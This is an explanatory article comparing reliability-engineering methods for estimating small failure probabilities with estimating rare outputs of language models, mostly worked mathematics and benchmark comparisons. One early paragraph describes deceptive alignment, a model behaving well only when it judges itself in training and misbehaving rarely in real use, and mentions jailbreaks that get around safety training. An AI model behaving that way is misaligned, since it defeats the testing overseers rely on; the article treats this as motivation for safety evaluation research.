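# How far reliability engineering benchmarks apply to rare language model outputs

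## What are the two problems being compared?

Reliability engineers estimate how likely a bridge, a tower or a machine is to fail when its loads and materials vary at random. Good designs fail rarely, so these probabilities are small. Over several decades, engineers have developed methods for estimating them and sets of test problems for comparing the methods. More recently, AI safety researchers have wanted to estimate equally small probabilities for language models. They call this task low-probability estimation. It involves estimating how often a model shows a behaviour too rare to appear in a random sample of practical size.

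In both problems, a random input goes into a fixed function, and the goal is to estimate the probability that the output lands in a small bad region. The problems differ in what the input is and how the function behaves.

### The probability that a structure fails

An engineer collects the uncertain quantities (loads, strengths, dimensions) into a random vector X with probability density f. The engineer then writes down a limit-state function g, which is zero or negative exactly when the system fails. The failure probability is

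P(g(X) ≤ 0) = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over all x with g(x) ≤ 0.

A steel bar with strength R carrying a load S fails when g = R − S is zero or less. Suppose R and S are independent Gaussian variables, where R has mean 200 kilonewtons and standard deviation 15, and S has mean 100 and standard deviation 20. The margin R − S is then also Gaussian, with mean 100 and standard deviation √(15² + 20²) = 25. The bar fails if the margin is at least four standard deviations below its mean, which has probability Φ(−4), or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Engineers call this number of standard deviations, 4, the bar's reliability index.

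The calculation is seldom this short for real structures. *Active learning for structural reliability* (Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret, 2021) includes a transmission tower of 172 bars among its test problems. Nine quantities vary at random, including the wind's load and direction, the weight of the cables and the yield stress of the steel. The tower fails when the stress in any bar exceeds the yield stress. The problem still compares load with strength, but the stress is now computed by a finite element simulation, a numerical calculation that treats the structure as many connected pieces. There is no known formula for the integral, and every evaluation of g takes computer time.

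### The probability that a model produces a given token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate to come next. Chatbots usually draw the next token at random, favouring those with high logits. Under argmax sampling, also called temperature 0, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so the output M(x) depends only on the input x.

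Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built their estimation problem on argmax sampling. They fix a distribution D over input sequences and a target token t, and ask for

P(M(x) = t) = P(Mₜ(x) > Mᵢ(x) for every other token i), with x drawn from D,

where Mᵢ(x) is the logit of token i. All the randomness sits in the input. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, express the same event through one number, the logit margin: the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The margin is positive when the target is the output. If g is defined as minus the logit margin, then, exact ties aside, the language model has a limit-state function like the bar's.

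Wu and Hilton's definition extends beyond single tokens to any yes-or-no property of the output that can be stated formally. For instance, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that a second model answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs.

### Why anyone wants such numbers

Language models are used so heavily that even very rare outputs can occur every day. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. A year later OpenAI reported more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁹ per message occurs two or three times a day on average, and one with probability 10⁻⁶ occurs 2,500 times.

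Testing before release involves far smaller volumes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries. If a model handles a thousand queries without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%.

A prompt that is very rare in training may also become common in use, especially when people search for it, as they do with "jailbreaks" that get around a model's safety training. Wu and Hilton add the case of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only when it classifies its situation as training. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that such a model would occasionally misclassify a test as real use. Its rate of catastrophic behaviour on a broad range of test inputs would therefore be higher than a harmless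 model's, even if testers never found an example. An estimate of this rate would only need to be accurate enough to tell the two models apart.

The argument from scale is simple arithmetic, and it holds as long as the test inputs resemble real messages. The argument from deception requires more, because someone has to specify an input distribution broad enough to include the dangerous cases. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a model might misbehave only on one particular input that the testers do not know about or cannot construct, in which case they could not determine whether it would do so.

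Wu and Hilton also suggest using these estimates in training. If an estimate is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, developers could train the model to lower it, and so reduce a risk without first finding an input that triggers it.

### Why plain sampling fails

The obvious method, which statisticians call Monte Carlo, is to draw N random inputs, count the failures and divide by N. If the true probability is p, the standard deviation of this estimate relative to p is

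√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np).

In N runs with failure probability p, the expected number of failures is Np, and estimating p to within a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. That means 10⁸ runs at p = 10⁻⁶ and 10¹¹ at p = 10⁻⁹. With far fewer than 1/p runs, the sample usually contains no failures, so the estimate is 0. Wu and Hilton point out that such an estimate can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. Liu, Didier and colleagues start from the same difficulty in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026).

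The great advantage of plain sampling is that its error doesn't depend on the number of inputs, their type or the shape of the failing region. For a given failure probability, a million runs give as precise an estimate for text as for a steel tower, so researchers in both fields resort to very large samples when they need a value to treat as true.

Most of the cheaper methods rest on one of two identities. The first is importance sampling. Instead of drawing inputs from f, one draws them from another distribution h that makes failure common, and corrects for the change by weighting:

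P(g(X) ≤ 0) = E[ 1{g(X) ≤ 0} · f(X)/h(X) ], with X drawn from h.

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For discrete inputs such as tokens, f and h are probabilities instead of densities. The identity is exact for any h that is positive for every failing input that f can produce.

The steel bar shows how many draws this can save. Let Z be its margin in standard deviations from the mean, so that the bar fails when Z ≤ −4. Plain sampling needs about 3.2 million draws for a 10% error. If we instead draw Z from a Gaussian centred on −4, half the draws fail, each failing draw carries the weight exp(4Z + 8), and about 450 draws give the same error. The saving depends on having a good h. If h almost never produces draws from some part of the failing region, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample may contain no sign of the error.

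The second identity is multilevel splitting, which engineers call subset simulation. It uses a falling series of thresholds t₁ > t₂ > … > tₘ = 0 and writes the small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(g ≤ 0) = P(g ≤ t₁) · P(g ≤ t₂ | g ≤ t₁) · … · P(g ≤ tₘ | g ≤ tₘ₋₁).

The product of six factors of 0.1 is 10⁻⁶, and a sample of moderate size is enough to estimate each factor. The algorithm draws an ordinary sample, sets t₁ so that a tenth of the points lie below it, and discards the rest. It then generates new points below t₁ by making small random moves from the points it kept (a Markov chain), sets t₂ in the same way, and continues until the threshold reaches 0. Parulekar and Liu use this product for language models, with the logit margin as the score and levels that rise towards 0. Splitting works only if g measures how close an input is to failing, because a yes-or-no result provides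 no intermediate levels.

### What a reliability benchmark contains

Moustapha and colleagues assembled 20 problems to compare 39 estimation strategies. Eleven come from a repository kept by the Dutch research organisation TNO, and most of the others come from earlier papers. Eight of the 20 have only two random inputs, five have 20 or more, and the largest has 100. Nearly all the limit-state functions are explicit formulas. The exceptions are two versions of a transmission tower, which fails in one version when it is overstressed and in the other when its tip moves more than 7 centimetres.

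Most of the failure probabilities are higher than the term "rare events" might suggest. Sixteen of the twenty lie between about 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻², and the other four lie between 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ and 7.8 × 10⁻⁷.

For the sixteen more frequent failures, Moustapha and colleagues calculated reference values by plain sampling, adding runs until the relative error fell to 1%. That takes about 10,000 failures, or some 44 million runs for the rarest of the sixteen. Reaching the same precision for a failure probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ would take more than 70 billion runs. For the remaining four, they used subset simulation with unusually generous settings, so the reference values for the rarest failures come from a version of one of the methods being compared.

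The rules allowed the strategies very few evaluations of g, because in engineering practice a single evaluation may be a long simulation. The limit was 130 evaluations for problems with two random inputs and 1,300 for problems with 100. Each strategy fits a surrogate, a fast approximation of g, to a handful of evaluated points and then chooses further points where they should help most.

### What the language model benchmark contains

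Wu and Hilton work with three small transformers, the type of neural network that underlies current language models. They have 1, 2 and 4 layers and share a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They were trained on web text and program code. The inputs come from eight artificial distributions.

| Name | Tokens per input | Content |
|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | Hexadecimal characters |
| camel | 33 | Capitalised word pieces, at their frequency in Python code |
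| colon | 34 | Python tokens, always ending with a colon |
| if | 34 | Python tokens, always starting with "if" |
| caps | 21 | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capitals and punctuation |
| english | 26 | English words and punctuation |
| spanish | 25 | Tokens at their frequency in Spanish text |
| icl | 29 | A spelling pattern ("A for …, R for …") with random matching words |

Within each distribution, the token at each position is independent of the others. This makes the inputs incoherent, but it also makes the exact probability of any input easy to compute as a product over positions. Importance sampling needs that probability for its weights. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on only the first four distributions and ran them on the other four after the methods were final, to avoid tuning them to the test.

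For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and recorded how often each token was the top prediction. They then randomly picked 256 targets from the tokens with frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The hex distribution had only 159 such tokens on the 2-layer model and 135 on the 4-layer model, so they used all of those. This gave 5,926 target probabilities, compared with the engineers' 20, although targets for the same model and distribution share one set of inputs. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ is expected to appear only about four times in 2³² runs, so the reference probabilities for the rarest tokens are noisy.

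Each estimation method received a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. Wu and Hilton chose this budget so that plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero, while one of their own methods, which recombines n samples into n² artificial ones, could in theory still estimate probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. Plain sampling does almost always give zero over most of the probability range, but not at the upper end. It finds at least one hit about 48% of the time when the true probability is 10⁻⁵, and about 6% of the time when it is 10⁻⁶.

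Wu and Hilton call the set-up unrealistic because its targets are harmless and a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out. The behaviours that worry people involve long stretches of generated text or actions in the world. Parulekar and Liu still reused the benchmark's models, distributions and reference values in 2026.

Only the engineers' four rarest problems fall within the range of probabilities that Wu and Hilton test, and the two kinds of input have little in common. The tower's nine inputs are continuous quantities. An analyst can make the wind a little stronger and watch the stress rise a little, and can re-express all nine as Gaussian variables. Moustapha and colleagues' version of importance sampling depends on this, since it centres h on the design point, the failing point of highest density in those Gaussian coordinates. A sequence of 33 hexadecimal tokens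 can't be adjusted slightly in the same way, because no token lies halfway between two others. A method that does very well on the 20 engineering problems may do so because it rests on a sound general principle, or because those problems have a smoothness and Gaussian inputs that text lacks, and its scores on them cannot show which. How much of that performance carries over to language models, and what kind of test problem could measure it?

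## What do reliability methods gain from smooth boundaries and Gaussian inputs?

Most of the engineers' faster methods begin by re-expressing each random input as a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The original inputs of a structure have different units and distributions. For example, the stiffness of the steel may follow a lognormal distribution, and the loads a Gumbel distribution, which is common for yearly maxima. After this change of coordinates, every problem has the same input distribution, and problems differ only in the shape of the failing region and in how g behaves around it. The faster methods save evaluations by assuming that both are fairly regular.

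### Standard normal space and the design point

For one continuous input X with distribution function F, the new coordinate is

u = Φ⁻¹(F(x)).

This sends the median of X to 0, and the value that X exceeds one time in a thousand to 3.09. (A discrete input has gaps between its values, so no such formula turns it into a Gaussian variable.) If the inputs depend on each other, an engineer can transform them one at a time, using the distribution of each given the values of the earlier ones. The result is a vector u of n independent Gaussian variables with density

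φₙ(u) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−|u|²/2).

These coordinates make up standard normal space. The density depends only on the distance |u| from the origin and falls quickly as |u| grows, so the failing point nearest the origin, called the design point u*, is also the one with the highest density.

The steel bar has strength R = 200 + 15u₁ and load S = 100 + 20u₂, so g = 100 + 15u₁ − 20u₂. The boundary g = 0 is a straight line, and its nearest point to the origin is (−2.4, 3.2), at distance 4. At that point, strength and load are both 164 kilonewtons. The most likely failure therefore combines a strength 2.4 standard deviations below its mean with a load 3.2 standard deviations above its mean.

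Broccardo and Royset's *Beyond the Design Point* defines two quantities that are both called the reliability index. One is the distance |u*|, which Hasofer and Lind introduced in 1974. The other is the number β for which the failure probability equals Φ(−β), and "reliability index" here always means β. Both are 4 for the bar, because its boundary is straight. They differ when the boundary bends or the failing region has several parts.

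Hasofer and Lind wanted an index that didn't depend on how the engineer wrote g. The conditions R − S ≤ 0 and R/S − 1 ≤ 0 describe the same failures, but earlier indices could give different values for them. Their index, the distance to the design point, depends only on which points fail.

### First- and second-order methods

The first-order reliability method, FORM, looks for the design point by minimising |u| subject to g(u) = 0, usually with the help of gradients. It then replaces the boundary with the flat plane that touches it at u*, which gives

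P ≈ Φ(−|u*|).

The second-order method, SORM, also measures how the boundary curves at u*. If κ₁, …, κₙ₋₁ are its principal curvatures, counted as positive where the boundary bends away from the origin, the estimate becomes

P ≈ Φ(−|u*|) · ∏ (1 + |u*|κᵢ)^(−1/2).

*The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) includes an example in which a system fails when u₁u₂ ≥ 6. The boundary is a hyperbola with two branches, each with a design point at distance √12, or about 3.46, from the origin. The exact failure probability, given by a formula with a Bessel function, is 3.96 × 10⁻⁴. FORM applied to both points gives 5.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 34% too high, because it counts the whole half-plane beyond each point as failure, while the branches bend away from the origin and leave part of each half-plane safe. SORM corrects for the curvature at each point, which multiplies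 the estimate by 1/√2 and gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, about 5% too low.

Both methods take very little computation, because they need only enough evaluations of g to find the design point and measure the boundary there. But they provide no measure of their own error. Chiron (2023) notes that this error is hard to assess, especially with several design points, and that the approximation of g may be wrong far from them.

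### What the methods achieve on a flat boundary

The simplest test problem is g(u) = β − a·u, where a is a vector of length 1. The design point is βa. Since a·u is a Gaussian variable with variance 1, the failure probability is Φ(−β), which is 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ when β = 4.75. FORM gives this probability exactly.

Importance sampling centred on the design point draws u from a Gaussian with mean βa and the same unit variances. Write v = a·u. The weight of a draw is the ratio of the two densities,

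w = φₙ(u)/φₙ(u − βa) = exp(β²/2 − βv).

To find the variance of the estimate, we need the average of w² over the new distribution, counting only failing draws. Multiplying by one factor of w turns an average over the new distribution into an average over the original one, so this equals the average of w over the original distribution:

∫ φ(v) exp(β²/2 − βv) dv = e^{β²} ∫ φ(v + β) dv = e^{β²} Φ(−2β),

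with both integrals running from β to infinity and φ the one-dimensional Gaussian density. The first equality comes from completing the square in the exponent. Subtracting the squared mean Φ(−β)² and dividing by it gives the relative variance of a single draw:

e^{β²} Φ(−2β)/Φ(−β)² − 1.

At β = 4.75 the relative variance is about 5.4. An average of N draws has a relative error of √(5.4/N), so about 540 draws give a relative error of 10%, compared with 10⁸ for plain sampling. The advantage grows as failures become rarer. At β = 6, where the failure probability is about 10⁻⁹, the relative variance is 6.9 and the method needs about 690 draws, while plain sampling needs 10¹¹.

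The number of inputs n doesn't appear in the formula because the shift changes only the coordinate along a. The other coordinates keep their original distribution, so they cancel from the weight. Spreading the draws 10% more widely in every direction breaks this cancellation. Each direction other than a then multiplies the average of w² by s²/√(2s² − 1) with s = 1.1, which is about 1.015. The total factor is about 4.5 with 100 inputs and over four million with 1,000. Au and Beck, in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions*, found that design-point sampling still works with many Gaussian inputs as long as the sampling distribution keeps nearly the same spread as the inputs.

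Line sampling also uses the direction of the design point. It draws random points on the plane through the origin perpendicular to that direction. From each point it follows a line parallel to the direction until g reaches zero, and computes the Gaussian probability beyond the crossing exactly. On a flat boundary every line crosses at distance β, so a single line gives the right answer. The method assumes that each line crosses the boundary once and that the search can move along the line in steps as small as it needs.

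Multilevel splitting needs neither gradients nor a design point. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) describes the standard version, in which a Markov chain proposes a small random change to each coordinate, keeps or drops each change according to the Gaussian density, and rejects the whole move if g rises above the current threshold. Small moves usually succeed because g changes little between neighbouring points. The method also needs low values of g to lie on the way to failure, so that the points move towards failure as the threshold falls. With typical settings, Beck and Zuev's formula gives about 120,000 evaluations to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁶ with 10% accuracy. That is about 1/800 of the number plain sampling needs, but over 200 times as many as design-point sampling needs here.

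Adaptive surrogate models assume that nearby inputs give similar values of g. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which engineers often call Kriging. Its main component is a function that specifies how strongly the values of g at two inputs should correlate (Moran and Morato, 2026, *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning*). After a few evaluations of g, the model provides a prediction μ(u) and an uncertainty σ(u) at every other point. A common rule is to evaluate g next where |μ|/σ is smallest, because the sign of g is most uncertain there. If g could jump between neighbouring inputs, an evaluation would give no information about the points around it.

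| Method | Property it uses | Cost of 10% accuracy on the flat boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | None | About 10⁸ evaluations |
| FORM | Gradients, and a boundary that is nearly flat around one nearest point | Exact once the design point is known |
| Importance sampling at u* | A dominant direction | About 540 draws, after finding u* |
| Line sampling | A dominant direction, with one crossing per line | One line, after finding u* |
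| Multilevel splitting | A g that falls steadily towards failure | About 120,000 evaluations |
| Adaptive surrogate | Nearby points behaving alike | n + 1 evaluations, if the surrogate is a linear function |

### Several failing regions

Engineers have a standard test for the case where one direction is not enough. The four-branch function has two inputs, and its g is the smallest of four components:

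- 3 + 0.1(u₁ − u₂)² − (u₁ + u₂)/√2
- 3 + 0.1(u₁ − u₂)² + (u₁ + u₂)/√2
- (u₁ − u₂) + 7/√2
- (u₂ − u₁) + 7/√2

The system fails if any component is zero or negative, so the safe region surrounds the origin and has failure regions on four sides. Two of the boundaries are curved and come within 3 of the origin, while the other two are straight and lie at distance 3.5. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (Yeh, 2026) reports a failure probability of 2.22 × 10⁻³ from 10⁹ samples. Each curved side contributes about 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ and each straight side about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴.

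FORM applied to one of the two nearest points gives Φ(−3), or 1.35 × 10⁻³. This is 61% of the true value, and it comes that close only because two errors partly cancel. The flat plane overstates the probability of the region behind it by half, and the estimate leaves out the other three regions. A few thousand importance samples centred on the same point will nearly always give about 8.8 × 10⁻⁴, or 40% of the true value. The method is unbiased in theory, but its samples almost never reach the opposite region, which lies six standard deviations from their centre.

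The usual remedy is to search for several design points and use a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each. But the number of failure regions is unknown when g is a simulation, and Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, warn that methods built on a few design points can overlook critical ones. Distance from the origin is also an imperfect guide to how much each region contributes to the failure probability. One variant of the four-branch function replaces the 7 in the straight components with a 6, which puts all four boundaries at distance 3. Each straight side then contributes 1.35 × 10⁻³, about 1.5 times as much as a curved side.

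Yeh measured how often surrogate methods miss a failing region. All the methods used the same kind of Gaussian process and the same stopping rule, and differed only in how they chose the next point to evaluate. One method chose each point with a gradient-based search from multiple starts. On three problems with four failing regions each, its estimate of the probability of at least one region was off by more than a factor of two in 59 of 60 runs.

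Across all methods, 198 of the 1,660 runs on problems of this kind had such a region, and all 198 underestimated the total. This is partly built into the comparison, because the estimate for every misjudged region was too low, but overestimates in other regions could have offset the shortfall and did not. On a problem with a failure probability of 3.5 × 10⁻³, one run gave 0.03% of the true value and four gave exactly zero. In 181 of the 198 runs, the budget ran out before the method met its stopping rule, which would have warned an engineer. In the other 17, the surrogate's estimated error had fallen to 2% or less, but the estimated failure probability was 11% to 62% too low.

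A simpler method did better at choosing one point at a time. It draws a large pool of candidates from the input distribution and evaluates g only at points from that pool, which spreads the evaluations over all the likely regions. Even so, in 5 of its 60 runs on the same three problems, it sampled no points in one of the regions.

### One region, and half the probability

FORM gives half the true failure probability for Yeh's truss of 23 bars, and missing regions can't explain the error. The truss has ten random inputs (loads, stiffnesses and cross-sections) and fails when the middle of the span sinks more than 12 centimetres. Yeh started the FORM search from 20 different places and reached the same design point every time, at distance 3.172, so the problem seems to have only one. That distance gives a failure probability of 7.6 × 10⁻⁴, while a sample of 10⁹ runs gives 1.52 × 10⁻³, a reliability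 index of 2.964.

The failure probability is higher than Φ(−3.172), which is the most it could be if the whole failing region lay beyond the flat plane at the design point. Some of the region must therefore lie on the near side of the plane, where the boundary bends back around the origin.

Three of the surrogate methods were also inaccurate on the same truss. They chose each new point by maximising a score that combined uncertainty about the sign of g with the density of the inputs. The density along the boundary peaks at the design point, and these methods placed their points at a median distance of 0.4 to 0.8 from it. After 200 evaluations, their median estimates were 31%, 73% and 92% of the reference value. The pool method, whose points were at a median distance of 3.5 from the design point, came within 1%. Nearly all the probability that the three methods missed was in failing regions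 far from the design point that the surrogate had classed as safe.

Yeh noticed this pattern only after seeing the truss results, and treats it as exploratory. Two later checks on existing runs support it. In all five sets of truss runs that Yeh re-examined, adding one point chosen by the pool method corrected more of the misclassified region than adding the highest-scoring point. On other problems with a single design point, methods that placed their points farther from it gave higher estimates in 16 of 20 comparisons. The four exceptions came from another truss, where there was no serious underestimate for the pattern to explain.

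### When g leads the wrong way

Multilevel splitting doesn't use the design point, so none of this applies to it directly. Its weakness is that it ranks points by the value of g everywhere between the origin and the boundary, whereas FORM depends only on where g is zero.

Breitung constructed small examples to show the consequences. One has two components and fails when u₁ ≥ 4 or u₂ ≥ 5, with 99% of the failure probability coming from u₁. The component for u₁ falls slowly until it nears its boundary, while the component for u₂ falls steeply at first and then slowly. As a result, only about one in 200 of the points below a threshold of 0.3 (those with u₁ > 3.7 or u₂ > 2) is on the u₁ side. An algorithm that keeps 50 points per level can easily keep none from that side. It then moves toward the farther boundary, at u₂ = 5, and estimates the failure probability as about Φ(−5), or 2.9 × 10⁻⁷,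 when the true value is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

If g were the smaller of 4 − u₁ and 5 − u₂, the same inputs would fail, but splitting would work. To show this dependence on the form of g, Breitung replaces one straight component of a second system with an S-shaped function that is zero in the same place, and reports that the estimate drops from about Φ(−4) to Φ(−5). The example with u₁ and u₂ is better evidence, because the printed formula for the second system doesn't support the reported drop. Its S-shaped component is already the smaller one near the origin and would still lead the points in the right direction.

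Another example has four identical failing regions, one in each quarter of the plane. In 50 runs of splitting, Breitung found all four design points only nine times. Losing a region has little effect on the estimate here, although Breitung takes it as a possible source of underestimation, because the regions are mirror images and the surviving points give the same conditional probability at each level as the lost ones would have. The runs do show that the algorithm often loses whole regions, which does more harm to the estimate when the regions differ, as u₁ and u₂ do.

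Breitung's broader complaint is that an engineer can't tell from the output that it is wrong. More samples would fix all of these examples, but an engineer who didn't already know the answer would have no reason to take them.

### Many inputs

Some engineering problems have thousands of inputs. To simulate a building in an earthquake, an engineer may treat the shaking at each time step as a separate random variable. Moustapha and colleagues excluded dynamic problems and those with hundreds of inputs from their benchmark because they need special treatment, so its 20 problems provide little evidence about this case.

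With n independent standard Gaussian inputs, the squared distance from the origin, |u|², has mean n and standard deviation √(2n). For n = 1,000, nearly all random points lie in a shell about 29 to 34 from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, but the region around it has so little volume that almost no samples fall there. *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems* (Katafygiotis and Zuev, 2008) uses this geometry to question the role of the design point. A design point at distance 4.75 is much closer to the origin than the shell is. Chiron explains that most of the failure probability comes from the shell, and that an approximation accurate around the design point may be wrong there.

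This does no harm when the boundary is flat. The failing points have an average coordinate of about 4.95 along a, slightly beyond the design point u*, and their other 999 coordinates are ordinary Gaussian draws. They lie about 32 away from u*, but the boundary has the same coordinate along a near them as it does at u*.

A very slight curve changes the answer. Take 1,001 inputs and let

g(u) = 4.75 − u₁ − 0.001(u₂² + … + u₁₀₀₁²).

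The design point is still at distance 4.75, and the boundary has moved by only 0.001 one unit to the side. But the sum in brackets is close to 1,000 for nearly every random point, so in practice the system fails when u₁ exceeds about 3.75. The failure probability is about 9 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 90 times the FORM estimate. SORM, which includes the curvature, gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, about a third too high.

Importance sampling centred on the same design point still works well. Repeating the earlier calculation with the boundary at 3.75 gives a relative variance of about 7, so about 700 draws are enough for 10% accuracy. The draws spread through the shell like ordinary samples, with u₁ shifted by 4.75, rather than gathering around the design point, and the method evaluates g where they fall.

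This works because the failing points in the shell lie in the same direction as the design point. Katafygiotis and Zuev argue that in strongly nonlinear problems they may lie in other directions, and conclude that choosing a good fixed sampling distribution is then practically impossible for high-dimensional problems in general. Many real structures are less difficult. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* acknowledges that FORM may work well in many engineering problems with a large number of inputs, but adds that the method provides no way to tell how accurate its result is. A design point gives a direction in which to push the samples, not the location of most of the failure probability, and even the direction has to be checked against samples from elsewhere.

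## What is lost when the input is a sequence of tokens?

A language model's input is a list of choices from a vocabulary, which has no scale, so token 500 isn't larger than token 499 in any useful sense. In a simplified version of Wu and Hilton's inputs, 30 tokens are each drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 1,000, giving 10⁹⁰ equally likely inputs. To use FORM or design-point sampling here, an engineer would first have to express the tokens as Gaussian variables.

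### Turning tokens into Gaussian variables

No formula turns a token into a single Gaussian value, but the reverse direction is possible. Number the tokens from 1 to 1,000, so that the cumulative distribution is F(k) = k/1,000. Then draw a standard Gaussian u and take

k = the smallest token number with F(k) ≥ Φ(u).

This rule gives every token the right probability. Chan, Papaioannou and Straub (2022) use it for discrete inputs in *An adaptive subset simulation algorithm for system reliability analysis* and note that it isn't one-to-one. A whole range of u values gives the same token. For example, token 1 corresponds to every u below −3.09, and token 500 to every u between −0.0025 and 0.

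The logit margin is therefore a step function of u. Its gradient is zero on every step and undefined at the edges, so it gives a gradient search no direction toward the design point.

The shape of the staircase also depends on the arbitrary numbering of the tokens. Suppose the model fails when the last three tokens are all one particular word, an event with probability 10⁻⁹. If that word is token 500, the origin is a failing point, so the distance to the design point is 0 and FORM gives Φ(0) = 0.5. If the same word is token 1, the nearest failing point has three coordinates of −3.09 and lies at distance 5.35, so FORM gives 4.3 × 10⁻⁸. Although Hasofer and Lind's index doesn't depend on how the engineer writes g, for tokens it depends on the order of the vocabulary.

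The numbering does less harm when the states have a natural order. For a pump that may be broken, at half capacity or at full capacity, the staircase at least only rises or only falls. Sorting tokens by their effect on the margin would also give such a staircase, but a token that raises the margin in one context may lower it in another.

Since the rule preserves all probabilities, plain sampling in the Gaussian coordinates remains correct. Methods that fit a smooth distribution in those coordinates work less well. *Bayesian improved cross entropy method for network reliability assessment* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, 2022) reports that network problems become harder after this transformation and that an adaptive form of importance sampling often fails to converge when applied to them.

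### The smallest possible change

Replacing one token is the smallest change to a text of fixed length, and it can reverse the meaning, as when "It is now safe to enter" becomes "It is not safe to enter". For each input in the example, 30 × 999 = 29,970 other inputs differ from it in one token.

The natural distance between two inputs is the number of positions at which they differ. Two random inputs differ at all 30 positions 97% of the time, so nearly every pair in a random sample is as far apart as possible. A surrogate model would have no nearby points to learn from.

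Distances between embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside a model, give a ranking of the possible substitutes for a token. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) approximates an infinitesimal change by swapping a token for one of its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. But each swap is still a discrete change, and two tokens with similar vectors can have different effects on the output.

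Computer scientists use a function's sensitivity to measure how easily such jumps change its answer. For a yes-or-no function of a binary string, *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) defines the sensitivity at an input as the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the answer. The extreme case is parity, which is 1 when the string contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so its sensitivity equals the length of the string.

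Trained transformers seldom behave like this. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) describes a bias towards functions of low average sensitivity. Transformers can represent parity in principle, for example, but have great difficulty learning it. For rare events, this bias gives little assurance of the smoothness that engineers rely on, because rarity alone makes average sensitivity low. If the answer is yes for a fraction p of all binary strings of length n, the average sensitivity is at most 2np, since every flip that changes the answer connects a yes to a no. With n = 30 and p = 10⁻⁷, that is at most 6 × 10⁻⁶. Almost no flip in a random input changes the answer, so a search can make progress only if the logit margin moves while the answer stays the same.

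### Gradients at points that are not text

The standard gradient is undefined for discrete inputs, as *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces* (2022) notes, but researchers can still compute one for a language model. They write each token as a one-hot vector, a list of 1,000 numbers with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. The network's first step multiplies this list by a matrix. That step works for any numbers, so software can differentiate a logit L with respect to all 30,000 entries. If G(i, b) is the derivative for token b at position i, then replacing token a with token b at that position should change the logit by about

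L(new) − L(old) ≈ G(i, b) − G(i, a).

One gradient thus gives an estimate for all 29,970 replacements. Wu and Hilton's importance samplers use this linear approximation to choose promising tokens.

The derivative describes the effect of a very small step, such as moving from one token to a mixture of 99% that token and 1% another. No text corresponds to that mixture, and training included nothing like it. Replacing the token means moving all the way to the other one, where the linear estimate may be badly wrong. For this reason, *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that models handle abnormally, restricts its search to a small neighbourhood of tokens.

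Two networks can give the same output on every text and still have different gradients, because the gradient depends on points that are not text. Let s be the sum of the three one-hot entries for the correct token in each of the last three positions. On real text, s is the number of correct tokens. One network computes its logit as the product of the three entries, and another computes max(0, s − 2). Both give 1 for the full triple and 0 for every other text. When two of the three tokens are correct, the first network's gradient identifies the missing token. The second network's function has a corner there, where software usually sets the gradient to 0. A search guided by gradients could therefore find the triple more easily in the first network.

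Some text generators avoid the discrete steps by moving through continuous vectors and converting the result back to words. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) examined several of these methods and concluded that none samples correctly from its intended distribution over text. That may be acceptable if the goal is only fluent sentences, but importance sampling needs the exact probability of every draw, so an unknown error in the sampling distribution causes an error in the estimate.

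### Two rare events

These losses don't matter equally for every event. Consider two events with the same 30 uniform tokens.

In event A, the model fails if at least 11 of the 30 tokens belong to a certain set of 50, which is 5% of the vocabulary. The number K of such tokens has a binomial distribution with mean 1.5, so

P(K ≥ 11) = Σ C(30, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95³⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷,

with the sum running from k = 11 to 30. About 10⁸³ different inputs fail, and each has probability 10⁻⁹⁰. No failing input is more likely than any other, so there is no design point.

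Sampling around one failing input gives a useless estimate. Suppose the input has K = 11, and each draw copies its token at each position half the time and uses a random token otherwise. A little under 1% of the draws fail, but a typical failing draw has copied 15 to 20 tokens, and its weight is below 10⁻³⁰. A few thousand draws would almost certainly give an estimate below 10⁻²⁰.

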